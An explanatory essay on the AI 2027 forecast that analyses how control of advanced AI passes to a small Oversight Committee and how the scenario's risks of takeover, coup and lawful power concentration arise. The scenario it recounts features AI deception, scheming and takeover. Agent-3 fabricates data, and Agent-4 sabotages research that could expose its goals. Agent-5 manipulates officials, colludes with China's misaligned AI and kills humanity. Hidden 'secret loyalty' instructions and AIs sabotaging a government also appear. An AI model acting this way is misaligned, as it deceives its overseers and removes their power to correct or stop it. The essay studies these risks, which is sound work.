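# Power concentration in the AI 2027 scenario and its influence on AI safety debate

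## What is AI 2027, and what kinds of danger does it describe?

*AI 2027* is a forecast, written as a story, of how artificial intelligence could develop from 2025 into the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 as the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over the work of AI research and soon surpass people at every mental task. In one of its two endings, the AI kills humanity. In the other, a small committee of company leaders and US officials keeps control of the AI.

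In August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo published a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. It anticipated sweeping controls on exports of AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He went on to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, he broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Larsen came from AI safety research and advocacy, and Dean specialises in forecasting the production and use of AI chips. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits these four with the content, which Alexander rewrote in livelier prose.

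The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They also drew on about 25 wargames and comments from more than 100 people, according to the *AI 2027* website.

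A wargame has 8 to 14 players and lasts about four hours. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms any human programmer and China has stolen a copy. Most games reach superintelligence but differ in almost everything else, including whether the AI follows human intentions. In some games, governments fail to act and so cede power to the leading company. The games can reveal moves that a lone writer would miss, but they cannot show how likely any outcome is, since the team chooses the starting position.

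The authors start the games from that position because it is the last point in the story that feels to them anywhere close to a robust prediction. Nearly everything that decides who controls the AI happens later, and they compare forecasting that period to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

The team first wrote the ending in which OpenBrain races ahead, which seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They then returned to the same branching point and wrote a more hopeful slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The slowdown ending is therefore the team's conditional forecast of roughly how humans would keep control of superintelligence, if they do.

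### Alignment, the Spec and superintelligence

Engineers train a modern AI system, a very large neural network, first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. Its behaviour comes from this training rather than from code written line by line. To steer the result, OpenBrain writes a Spec, a document that sets out the goals, rules and principles its AI should follow. Real companies have similar documents, such as OpenAI's model spec and Anthropic's constitution. OpenBrain's early Spec combines broad aims, such as assisting the user and not breaking the law, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts.

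Alignment is the work of getting an AI to hold the goals its developers intended. An AI with other goals is misaligned. Nobody can check an AI's goals by looking inside its network. One of OpenBrain's models, Agent-3, sometimes fabricates data before its honesty training. As the training goes on, researchers see fewer fabrications, but they cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

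AI 2027 defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending. Progress is fast because each generation of AI helps build the next. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI lets the company make a week and a half of progress on algorithms in one week. By September 2027, the company makes a year of progress in a week, so even a lead of a few months over a rival becomes an enormous gap in ability.

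### The plot

OpenBrain sets out to build AI that is good at AI research, to beat China and its American rivals. This strategy succeeds during 2026. China, which is short of advanced chips, concentrates its AI work around one company, DeepCent. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in February 2027, but OpenBrain stays ahead. By September it runs 300,000 copies of a newer system, Agent-4, at about fifty times human speed, and its scientists can barely follow the work.

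Agent-4 has goals of its own and quietly sabotages research that could expose them. The safety team finds worrying signs but no proof. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and amid the outcry the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee. The committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind, and the story splits on its six-to-four vote.

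In the race ending, the majority votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to politicians and generals, then makes a deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned. The two create a joint successor, which waits until robots fill much of the world and then, in 2030, wipes out humanity with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, a majority of the committee votes to slow down. Outside experts join the project and catch Agent-4 lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. Its replacements reason in readable English, so researchers can find and correct bad goals. The eventual superintelligence obeys the committee. It makes a deal with China's misaligned AI, which betrays the Chinese government. Poverty disappears, many diseases become curable, and people settle the solar system under a world government that the United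 States plainly controls.

### Three dangers

In an AI takeover, the AI pursues goals that nobody meant it to have, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. OpenBrain's training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and the company could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases. As a result, Agent-4 developed drives towards research, knowledge and influence, and it treats the Spec as an annoying constraint, much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulation. It then builds Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. No human wants the resulting takeover, including the committee members who voted to continue.

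In an AI-enabled coup, people use an obedient AI to take state power illegitimately. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, a few of the people in charge fantasise in November 2027 about taking over the world, but nobody goes through with it. A small group of executives and security staff could slip hidden instructions into the Spec, so that the AIs kept professing obedience to the company and the government while serving the group. AI 2027 calls this a secret loyalty.

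A small group can also gain unchecked power without seizing it. An amendment to a government contract creates the Oversight Committee, and its members gain control of superintelligence through official decisions. Most of them have never stood for election. The 2028 election takes place on schedule, and the committee keeps it mostly fair. But even the richest tycoon of 2029 ranks below the few people who control the AIs, and those few largely determine whether the public can ever overrule them.

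Solving alignment removes the danger of an AI takeover but leaves the other two in place. An aligned AI follows its instructions, but someone still has to decide whose instructions count and which ones it should refuse. Kokotajlo and colleagues ask, "but which humans? Any orders?" when OpenBrain's AI begins to look controllable. The Spec is vague at that point, though it seems to place the company's leadership at the top of the chain of command. If the AI followed the Spec faithfully, it might well help a leader who wanted to misuse it.

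Successful alignment could even make a coup more tempting. In the story, some people who consider seizing power hold back partly because they worry that the AIs might betray them, and dependable AIs would remove that worry. Usurpers would also no longer need to rely on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order.

However, AI 2027 points out that developers who can align an AI to a particular person can very likely align it to the rule of law as well. Researchers who can read an AI's reasoning for signs of misaligned goals can also check it for hidden loyalties. Alignment research therefore supplies much of what a defence against coups would need. But somebody must choose to use those tools, and the people who approve the Spec may gain the most from leaving the safeguards out.

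Making AIs obey the law gives less protection against people who hold power lawfully. Suppose the Spec tells the AIs to follow the chief executive's orders, and he orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. The authors think this "would probably not even be illegal", so AIs that never broke a law might still comply. The chief executive would then have the means for a coup. Lawful concentration of power differs from a coup, but a determined person could move from one to the other in small steps.

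Spreading control over AI more widely also would not, by itself, solve misalignment. If Congress had controlled OpenBrain in the race ending, Agent-5 would have had different people to deceive.

*AI 2027* has two endings that differ mainly in the fate of the misaligned AI. Both begin in the same October with "the misalignment and concentration of power issues" already present, and the slowdown ending resolves only the misalignment. A note to the race ending borrows the term "conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* for people able to shape all later generations as they please. The note names Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts as the conditioners in the race ending, and the members of the Oversight Committee as the conditioners in the slowdown ending.

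Short versions of the plot tend to blur the difference between a coup and lawful control. AI 2027's *Summary* lists misaligned goals and total human control of superintelligence as separate risks, but it titles the last part of the slowdown ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover", although the committee overthrows no American institution in the story. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the alternative to extinction as "an irreversible concentration of power". This is a stronger claim than the scenario makes, since its appendix leaves open whether the committee gives up its power or makes it permanent.

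### A forecast, and its dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues endorse neither ending. They think the vote to slow down is better than the vote to race, but they reject many of the choices in both branches and consider the slowdown ending optimistic about technical alignment. The slowdown ending is their best guess at how humanity might muddle through, with help from luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They included this disclaimer partly because many people, most notably at OpenAI and Anthropic, seemed to them to be aiming for something like that ending. They invited disagreement and offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

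When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered the year in the title the single most likely one for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July.

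In November 2026 the project's forecasts shifted back towards the original date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate.

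## How does control of the leading AI pass to a small group?

In the scenario, control of OpenBrain's AI passes to fewer and fewer people between January and October 2027. Each step has an ordinary justification, such as keeping the technology from Chinese spies, and each leaves somebody less able to object. By the time researchers find evidence against Agent-4, ten people can decide what to do about it.

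### Secrecy and the defence contract

In late 2026, the US Department of Defense begins hiring OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. The contract is public, but OpenBrain draws little attention to it. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine an Other Transaction Authority agreement, a federal contract exempt from the usual procurement rules. They are not confident that the government would choose this route and picked it to be concrete. The White House later uses the contract whenever it wants more control over the company. It adds security requirements in February 2027, security clearances in May and the Oversight Committee in October, all without a vote in Congress.

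In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. It cites safety, because tests suggest that an escaped copy might be able to hack into other servers and keep copies of itself running there. The company's real aim is to use Agent-2 for its own research. Only 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials officially know what the model can do. Of the 200 staff, 140 work on making AI more capable and 10 on alignment. The 50 officials all come from the executive branch, 15 of them from the White House and the rest from defence, energy, cybersecurity and AI safety bodies. Chinese spies have also penetrated the group, so the Chinese government knows more about Agent-2 than Congress does.

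The public cannot object to a system it doesn't know about, and each month of secrecy hides more progress as research speeds up. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms, so a month of secrecy in early 2027 hides about three months of progress at the old speed. By September, a month of secrecy hides about four years of progress. AI safety researchers had long treated the ability to automate AI research as the most important danger sign, and OpenBrain cites that danger as a reason to tell the public less.

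OpenBrain tells the White House about Agent-2 in February, presenting it to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". The White House can also help the company by cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing down its competitors. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that Congress and the courts cannot stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. This premise deserves more than a footnote, because much of the later sequence would be open to challenge if Congress could act within a few months.

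Kokotajlo explains these motives more fully in his April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects company leaders to hide their best systems because they fear a public backlash, faster competition and enemies who might shut the project down. He also expects them to tell the President, and argues that even leaders working against the interests of all humanity would do so, because a President who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might close it. If the President is already helping to keep the technology out of Chinese hands, the President will regard the whistleblower as a traitor, and the White House can help discredit the story.

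Kokotajlo thinks that telling the President does not give the project a competent outside judge, because the President lacks the expertise to assess whether the AI is safe and every expert he brings in could leak. Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, as a precedent. Its leaders kept it hidden from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but Soviet spies found out about it anyway.

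### Employees, allies and rivals lose their leverage

After China steals Agent-2 in February, the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. In May the defence contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly, but the company sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers. It fears that the safety sympathisers might become whistleblowers.

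A measure against Chinese espionage therefore also removes some of the people most likely to raise an alarm about the AI. Even so, one spy keeps passing secrets to Beijing until the government catches the spy in August by wiretapping employees, and an insider leaks the evidence against Agent-4 in October.

Automation makes these dismissals easy. A company usually has to listen to its skilled staff, because they can slow the work down or resign. By June, most people at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully to the research. The best researchers still help with planning and judgement, and research would slow by half if they all left. But they know their labour will matter for only a few more months.

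America's allies lose their say because of how OpenBrain defines deployment. The company had agreed to share its models with the British government's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company. The agreement therefore does not cover a model that OpenBrain uses only for its own research, which is the use that matters most in the scenario. In August the United States finally gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, limited access to Agent-3, a month before Agent-4 arrives.

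In July, rival American companies see that they can no longer compete, since their newest AIs are only now approaching the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January. They call for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has enough support from the President to prevent it. Warnings from companies with a commercial motive are also easy to dismiss, even when they are sound.

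AI 2027 assumes that OpenBrain's rivals are weak. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes several companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026 and explores a variant in which two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only a month.

OpenBrain responds to the call for regulation by announcing that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. The public now has a better idea of what AI can do, and 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain while 25% approve. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market and concentrates on beating China. Public anger hurts the government politically but does not yet change who makes decisions about the AI.

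In August the White House draws up a plan for the President to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, if China threatens America's lead. He could take the data centres of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20% to 50%, or from twice DeepCent's share to five times it. The extra 30 percentage points would come from the 50% that other American companies hold, so they would lose about three-fifths of their computing power.

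The legal basis for such a plan has some support outside the scenario. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defence, and lets the President control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A government could in effect ban the training of leading AI models outside its own project by monopolising the necessary computing power, without formally nationalising any company.

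Kokotajlo and colleagues expect severe political and legal problems if the rival chief executives resist. They suggest that the government could overcome this resistance by bringing the executives into the project. Their companies would lose their independence, but the executives would join the small group in control. The plan is still a contingency when the story branches, and the President carries it out only in the slowdown ending.

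### The leak and the Oversight Committee

In September, OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until the team can run further tests. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could let China take the lead. The disagreement stays inside the company until October, when the team's memo leaks and the public first hears about Agent-4.

People who had lost influence all object at once. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments learn that the United States had been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

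Neither Congress nor foreign governments can stop Agent-4 directly. A congressional subpoena can force an executive to testify but cannot shut down a data centre, and foreign governments have no authority over OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, Congress eventually passes payments for displaced workers, but these do not change who controls the AI.

The White House is already nervous about the speed of AI progress. It worries that the AI may be misaligned, that the private company OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, and that AI will cause more familiar harms such as job losses. The worry about OpenBrain adds to the one about misalignment, because even an obedient AI might serve a company whose aims differ from those of the United States. These concerns lead the government to tighten its control over OpenBrain.

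The White House amends OpenBrain's defence contract to create the Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit alongside the company's leaders. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down after intense protests by employees. The staff can evidently still block a decision when they act together. The chief executive they protected then takes part in the argument over Agent-4. The White House tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government has now established proper oversight.

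The leak therefore achieves more than Kokotajlo's essay suggests it would. The President does not simply treat the whistleblower as a traitor, and the government changes how it supervises the company. But the committee brings in people from the two institutions that already knew about the project. It reduces the company's power to act alone, which was one of the White House's worries. It gives no seat to Congress, rival companies or outside scientists, and the public cannot remove a member.

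### The six-to-four vote

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it seriously risks an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

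The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. This is much closer to what the executives want than to what the researchers asked for. It also lets members vote to continue while feeling that they have taken the warning seriously.

In AI 2027, the committee votes six to four in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other. Two members changing their votes would reverse either result. In the scenario, continuing leads to human extinction, while slowing down leads to humanity's expansion across the solar system.

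The margin may be even thinner for the slowdown than for the race. If one member of either majority switched sides, the vote would end in a five-to-five tie, and Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say what would happen then. If a tie left the existing policy in place, as it does in many committees, OpenBrain would keep using Agent-4. One defection would then defeat the slowdown, but the members who wanted to race could lose one of their six votes and still get their way.

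The scores are a storytelling device and don't measure how likely each result is. But they do show that the split comes only from how the members respond to the memo, the Chinese competition and the public anger, which are the same in both branches.

AI 2027 gives the committee members strong reasons to continue. The one they discuss openly is fear of China. The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario adds a more personal one, which is that the OpenBrain leaders and senior defence officials making the decision "stand to lose a lot of power" by slowing down. Kokotajlo's essay adds that people in charge have a motive to believe that they have not taken huge risks and that the safety methods they approved were sound. Members who have spent a year telling the President that the AI is obedient would find it awkward to vote that it may not be.

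The slowdown majority responds to immense public pressure and to its own fear of misalignment. Members have a selfish reason for that fear, since an AI that escaped human control would threaten them too. The public has some influence over the decision, but only because the leak gave it something to react to. That influence also depends on whether the members choose to listen, and in the race ending the same outcry fails to produce a majority for slowing down.

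After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and its leaders easily persuade themselves that they have dealt with the risk. The worried members of the safety team can keep looking for evidence, but the outvoted minority has no court, regulator or legislature ready to review the decision.

### How the committee loses power in the race ending

Agent-5 replaces Agent-4 in November 2027 and quickly becomes useful to the committee that is supposed to control it. It offers the members profitable products, effective lobbying in Washington, help with defence research and a decisive victory over China. They have little reason to refuse, because they have already decided that the AI is probably safe, nothing visibly bad has happened since, and China remains only a few months behind. The jubilant members grant Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas, and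 the committee plays no further part in the scenario.

The President gets another chance to stop that same month. China's leader has heard his own researchers argue that AI is misaligned, and he is frightened enough to offer unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans support negotiations, but their preference again has no effect on the outcome. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he agrees with them.

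In December, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders gain direct access to Agent-5. Congress had not been among those who knew about Agent-2 in January. Almost everyone with access talks to Agent-5 for hours every day. Within a few months, most senior officials trust it as an adviser and would feel disabled without it.

Some officials refuse to use Agent-5, but they lose ground to rivals who accept its help. Each official therefore has a reason to depend on it, even if all of them would be safer without it. Agent-5 also passes messages between politicians and suggests bargains that serve its own aims. Officials who accept these bargains see them as useful political deals and get the credit for them.

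Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately have Agent-5 persuade people through ordinary office politics and lobbying, without assuming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. They think the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at these as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is easier to believe because Agent-5 has advantages that no lobbyist has. It gives faster and better advice than anyone else, and its listeners already want to believe that it is trustworthy. It also advises most of the important people at once, whereas a human lobbyist usually faces others who are paid to argue the opposite.

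Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it prefers to work through existing institutions. The government therefore does not fall on any single day, but AI 2027 identifies that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, and the authorities almost always give it. AI 2027 earlier compares OpenBrain's staff to a board of directors that can barely follow what its company is doing, and the government is now in much the same position. Its approval is still formally required, but it no longer understands enough to refuse for good reasons.

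The military gives up control in a similar way. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using its AI to build terrifying new weapons, and they set aside their discomfort about removing humans from military decisions. China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing, so each side trusts its own AI with more because it fears the other.

By this stage, prosperity has removed the public pressure that led to the committee's creation, and voters have little reason to object. The economy grows extremely fast, new medicines arrive every week, and politicians who take Agent-5's advice are generous to people who lose their jobs. People joke about AI safety researchers because the disasters they predicted have not happened.

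In late 2029, leaders and managers are still doing their jobs, but AI 2027 calls this a charade. The joint successor to the American and Chinese AIs already has the power to defeat humanity. In early 2030 it still asks for permission to expand into areas where people live, and a captured government grants it. A few months later the AI kills almost everyone, including the people who had voted to keep Agent-4 running.

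In his essay, Kokotajlo traces both endings to the same small committee. If the AI its members approve is aligned, they may hold more power than anyone before them. Their power lasts beyond 2027 only in this case. If the AI is misaligned, they will probably believe it is safe. The committee's small size then helps the AI, which has few people to persuade at the start and few informed outsiders to contradict it. The members hand over their authority through a series of approvals, much as others had lost theirs through a series of contract terms and security rules.

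## What power does the committee hold in the slowdown ending, and what limits it?

In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee shuts down Agent-4 and keeps its own authority, which by April 2028 extends to a superintelligence. The rules its members write for themselves in November 2027 make it hard for any one member to take control of the AIs, but let the members do almost anything they agree on.

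### How OpenBrain absorbs its rivals

OpenBrain loses its lead over China by slowing down. The company spends October training Safer-1, an AI whose reasoning researchers can read in English. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. DeepCent meanwhile keeps advancing quickly, and by December the two companies' AIs are about equally capable.

In November the President turns to the contingency plan the White House drew up in August. He uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

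The rival companies' chief executives could have delayed the plan with lawsuits. They cooperate because they want to keep some power and have less faith in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain does. In exchange for a place in the project, they do not sue and they accept token payments for their computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a soft nationalisation. The scenario does not mention the companies' shareholders, who would presumably bear the cost.

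Americans outside OpenBrain still control about 20% of the world's AI computing power, twice DeepCent's share. But it is in small clusters, runs critical applications or would be too hard to secure, so nobody could easily gather it to train a competing AI.

The merger also deprives the public of OpenBrain's best-informed critics, because the leaders of the companies that called for regulation in July now share control of the project. But the executives are still competitors with big egos, and they now watch each other from inside the committee.

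### The committee's rules

The committee had ten members when it voted on Agent-4. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and the companies it absorbed, and five to ten government officials, including the President. These 10 to 20 people control the leading AI.

The committee's members write rules because they distrust each other. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the members who fantasise about taking over the world would not put it that way even to themselves. Each can see his own power grab as a way to prevent someone else's. An executive thinks he must act before the President secures the AIs' personal loyalty, while the President thinks that nobody voted for the chief executive who controls the AIs now.

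This fear predates the scenario. In an email that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned both men against a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to".

The committee adopts four rules:

- Any change to the Spec needs sign-off from the full committee.
- Orders from project leaders outrank orders from other people in the project, and orders that the committee has formally approved outrank those of any individual leader.
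- AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every interaction with the models, except for consumers' conversations.

"Sign-off from the full committee" could mean that every member must agree. It could also mean that the whole committee must vote, so that a chief executive or a small subgroup cannot change the Spec alone. The six-to-four vote on Agent-4 suggests majority rule, but the committee held that vote before it wrote these rules.

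Under majority rule, six members out of ten, or eleven out of twenty, could rewrite a superintelligence's goals. Under unanimity, any member could block a dangerous change, but also a new safeguard for the public. Kokotajlo and colleagues also do not say how many votes are needed to formally approve an order or to change the rules themselves.

The committee relies on the AIs to apply most of these rules, and people become less able to check whether they do. Researchers can follow the reasoning of Safer-1 and Safer-2 but not all the reasoning of Safer-3, which arrives by February 2028, and they depend on Safer-2 to examine it.

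The logs are also far too long for anyone to read. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Safer-3 at 75 times human speed, which amounts to 30 million people thinking round the clock. A member who suspects a colleague has to ask an AI assistant to search the logs and then trust what it reports.

### Three requests

Suppose that the committee has 15 members in March 2028, and that Safer-3 receives three requests.

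In the first, a member asks how her preferred candidate could win a swing state and wants nobody else to know. None of the four rules forbids Safer-3 from answering, but her question appears in the logs, where members who support the other candidate can find it. They can demand the same help or ask the committee to ban such advice. The result is the same in AI 2027, where the monitoring agreement makes it impossible to get campaign advice secretly.

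This protection depends on the members disagreeing. If all 15 supported the same candidate, the only people who would see the request in the logs would have no reason to object.

The exemption for consumers may also become a loophole. It seems harmless in November 2027 because consumers cannot use the most powerful models, but in May 2028 the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 that is still superhuman. A committee member could then seek advice through an ordinary account, unless the committee had changed the rule. The advantage would be limited, since the rival campaign could use the same model.

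In the second request, the President, acting alone, orders Safer-3 to design a successor that will obey him personally in a constitutional crisis. Safer-3 should refuse because the committee has not approved this change to a future AI's goals.

The President then orders Safer-3 to begin a new cyberattack on DeepCent. If the committee has formally ruled this out, the committee's order takes priority. If it has never considered the question, Safer-3 may obey the President until the other members notice and overrule him. They would have to be quick, since a copy of Safer-3 does about three days of thinking in an hour. The rules also don't specify what happens when two leaders give contradictory orders, or whether the President can command military AIs separately as commander-in-chief.

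The story suggests that the President has more freedom than an ordinary member. In February 2028, Safer-3 outlines three strategies the United States could take towards China: hold back, race for an overwhelming advantage or make a deal. The President chooses to race after consulting his advisers and the committee, although China is already making vague threats of war. The committee must approve changes to the Spec, but it seems only to advise on a decision that could lead to nuclear war. AI 2027 describes the President both as a member of the committee and as the person who oversees the new leadership, but does not explain how the two roles fit together.

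In the third request, ten of the 15 members agree to help the Vice President win the election and formally approve an order that gives only his campaign access to Safer-3. If a majority is enough to approve an order, this one has the highest priority in the chain of command. It changes neither the Spec nor the goals of future AIs. The other five members can see the order in the logs, but they already knew about it. The majority has made the election unfair without breaking any rules.

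A majority that wanted to falsify the vote count might have more trouble. OpenBrain's early Spec included an instruction that its AI not break the law, and if that instruction is still there, the majority would first have to remove it. The five dissenters could block the removal only if sign-off must be unanimous. Otherwise they would have to go to Congress or the press, a step the rules neither provide for nor protect.

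The rules thus restrain members from acting against each other, but they don't restrain the committee as a whole from acting against the public. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the open logs as a way to stop members from getting superintelligent help in plotting against each other.

In March 2028 the committee members discuss whether to rewrite the Spec to balance everyone's interests. They ask whether "everyone" means all humans, only Americans, or some compromise that gives each committee member's view equal weight. They also ask whether they need safeguards against the committee itself. Nobody outside the committee can make them answer these questions, and they mostly avoid doing so because they have more pressing matters to deal with.

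### The 2028 election

In March 2028 the Vice President is running for President and trailing badly. Most voters want AI development to stop. He campaigns on the administration's record of preventing OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence. In April OpenBrain completes Safer-4, a superintelligence.

Safer-3 could already be the world's best campaign adviser, so the committee has to decide who may use it. Some members argue that the sitting government should be able to ask it which policies people want, since this would benefit the public too. Others reply that the same argument applies to every candidate. The committee eventually gives both major parties equal access.

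Some members support this decision on principle. Others fear that a colleague would expose an unfair arrangement, and that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly. Institutions that don't control the AIs still influence the committee because its members do not yet want an open conflict with them. This influence depends on an insider being willing to disclose such an arrangement.

By September the President has several allies on the committee, and few members want the opposition to win, but enough vote to keep the election fair. If the AI writes speeches for one candidate, it will also write them for the other. If it advises the President on how to handle a crisis, the opposition can get the same advice and try to stop him from taking the credit.

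Even with equal advice, the contest is not entirely equal. A President can carry out popular policies that an opposition candidate can only promise. The smaller version of Safer-4 released in May also has undisclosed instructions to improve public feeling about AI. Voters' anger about AI was one of the Vice President's main problems, so reducing it probably helps him more than his opponent.

The government also conceals the real terms of its peace treaty with China. In July 2028 China's AI, DeepCent-2, secretly tells Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray the Chinese government. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 do more or less as it likes on Earth. It will also help replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state in return for a few more per cent of space.

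Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 also draft a decoy treaty for the public, which promises peace and gives both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells its own government only about the decoy. Americans welcome the treaty, and the Vice President's poll numbers rise sharply.

The secret agreement limits the committee by requiring both countries to replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, an AI that the two superintelligences design together. Consensus-1 must put enforcing the treaty ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. Once most chips have been replaced, the committee can no longer simply order the AIs to break the agreement.

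The same technology could in principle have protected the public, because an AI that puts a treaty above all later orders could presumably put free elections or the authority of Congress above them too. In the story, the committee has a way to bind itself permanently in the summer of 2028 but uses it only for the bargain with DeepCent-2.

At town hall meetings, voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He refers vaguely to a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand Safer-4, leaving out the President and several technology executives who also sit on the committee. His opponent demands more information and says Congress should control the AIs. The Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, and most of the public accepts this. He leads by five points in September and wins easily in November.

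The election gives voters a choice about the committee's future, since one candidate wants to take control of the AIs away from it. But they choose without knowing who the members are or what the treaty really says. The President's allies allow a mostly fair election and their candidate wins, so the committee never has to decide whether to hand power to an opponent who wants to dismantle it.

### The world of 2029 and 2030

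Life improves quickly after the election. Robots, fusion power and cures for many diseases become common. A basic income and foreign aid end poverty, even in developing countries, but inequality rises sharply as investors in AI become billionaires and trillionaires. Some people take makeshift government jobs, while others live on the basic income.

Ordinary people lose much of their economic leverage. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the United States to a poor country with giant oil fields, because nearly all government revenue will soon come from taxing or nationalising the AI companies. Such a government has less need to care whether workers are healthy, skilled and willing to work than one that depends on their taxes. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo warns that governments may have little incentive to care about citizens who are "just mouths to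 feed".

The AI, now called Safer-∞ because it never stops improving, advises people through their phones. It tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics", which AI 2027 does not list. It is also good enough at public relations to smooth over much of the potential dissent against the government. A superintelligent surveillance system watches the population but mostly targets real crime.

The government leaves most personal choices to individuals, but it must decide who owns the resources of space, what rights digital minds have, and whether people may upload their brains and make unlimited copies of themselves. It must also decide what it may keep secret indefinitely, and whether people may use AI to convert their neighbours or to ensure that their children never lose their faith. These decisions could shape society for a very long time, and the ending leaves open whether elected representatives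 or the committee will make them.

Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its own AIs sabotage the attempt. Drones help turn the protests into a bloodless coup, and democratic elections follow. The American and Chinese superintelligences had been planning this for years.

The slowdown ending therefore does include an AI-enabled seizure of a state, although the state is China. Who decided on it is less clear. The White House knew that DeepCent-2 had offered to help overthrow the Chinese government, but Kokotajlo and colleagues never show the President or the committee ordering a coup. Either they approved it offstage, or their AI planned the overthrow of a nuclear power without a specific order, which would mean that the committee controls its AI less closely than it seems to.

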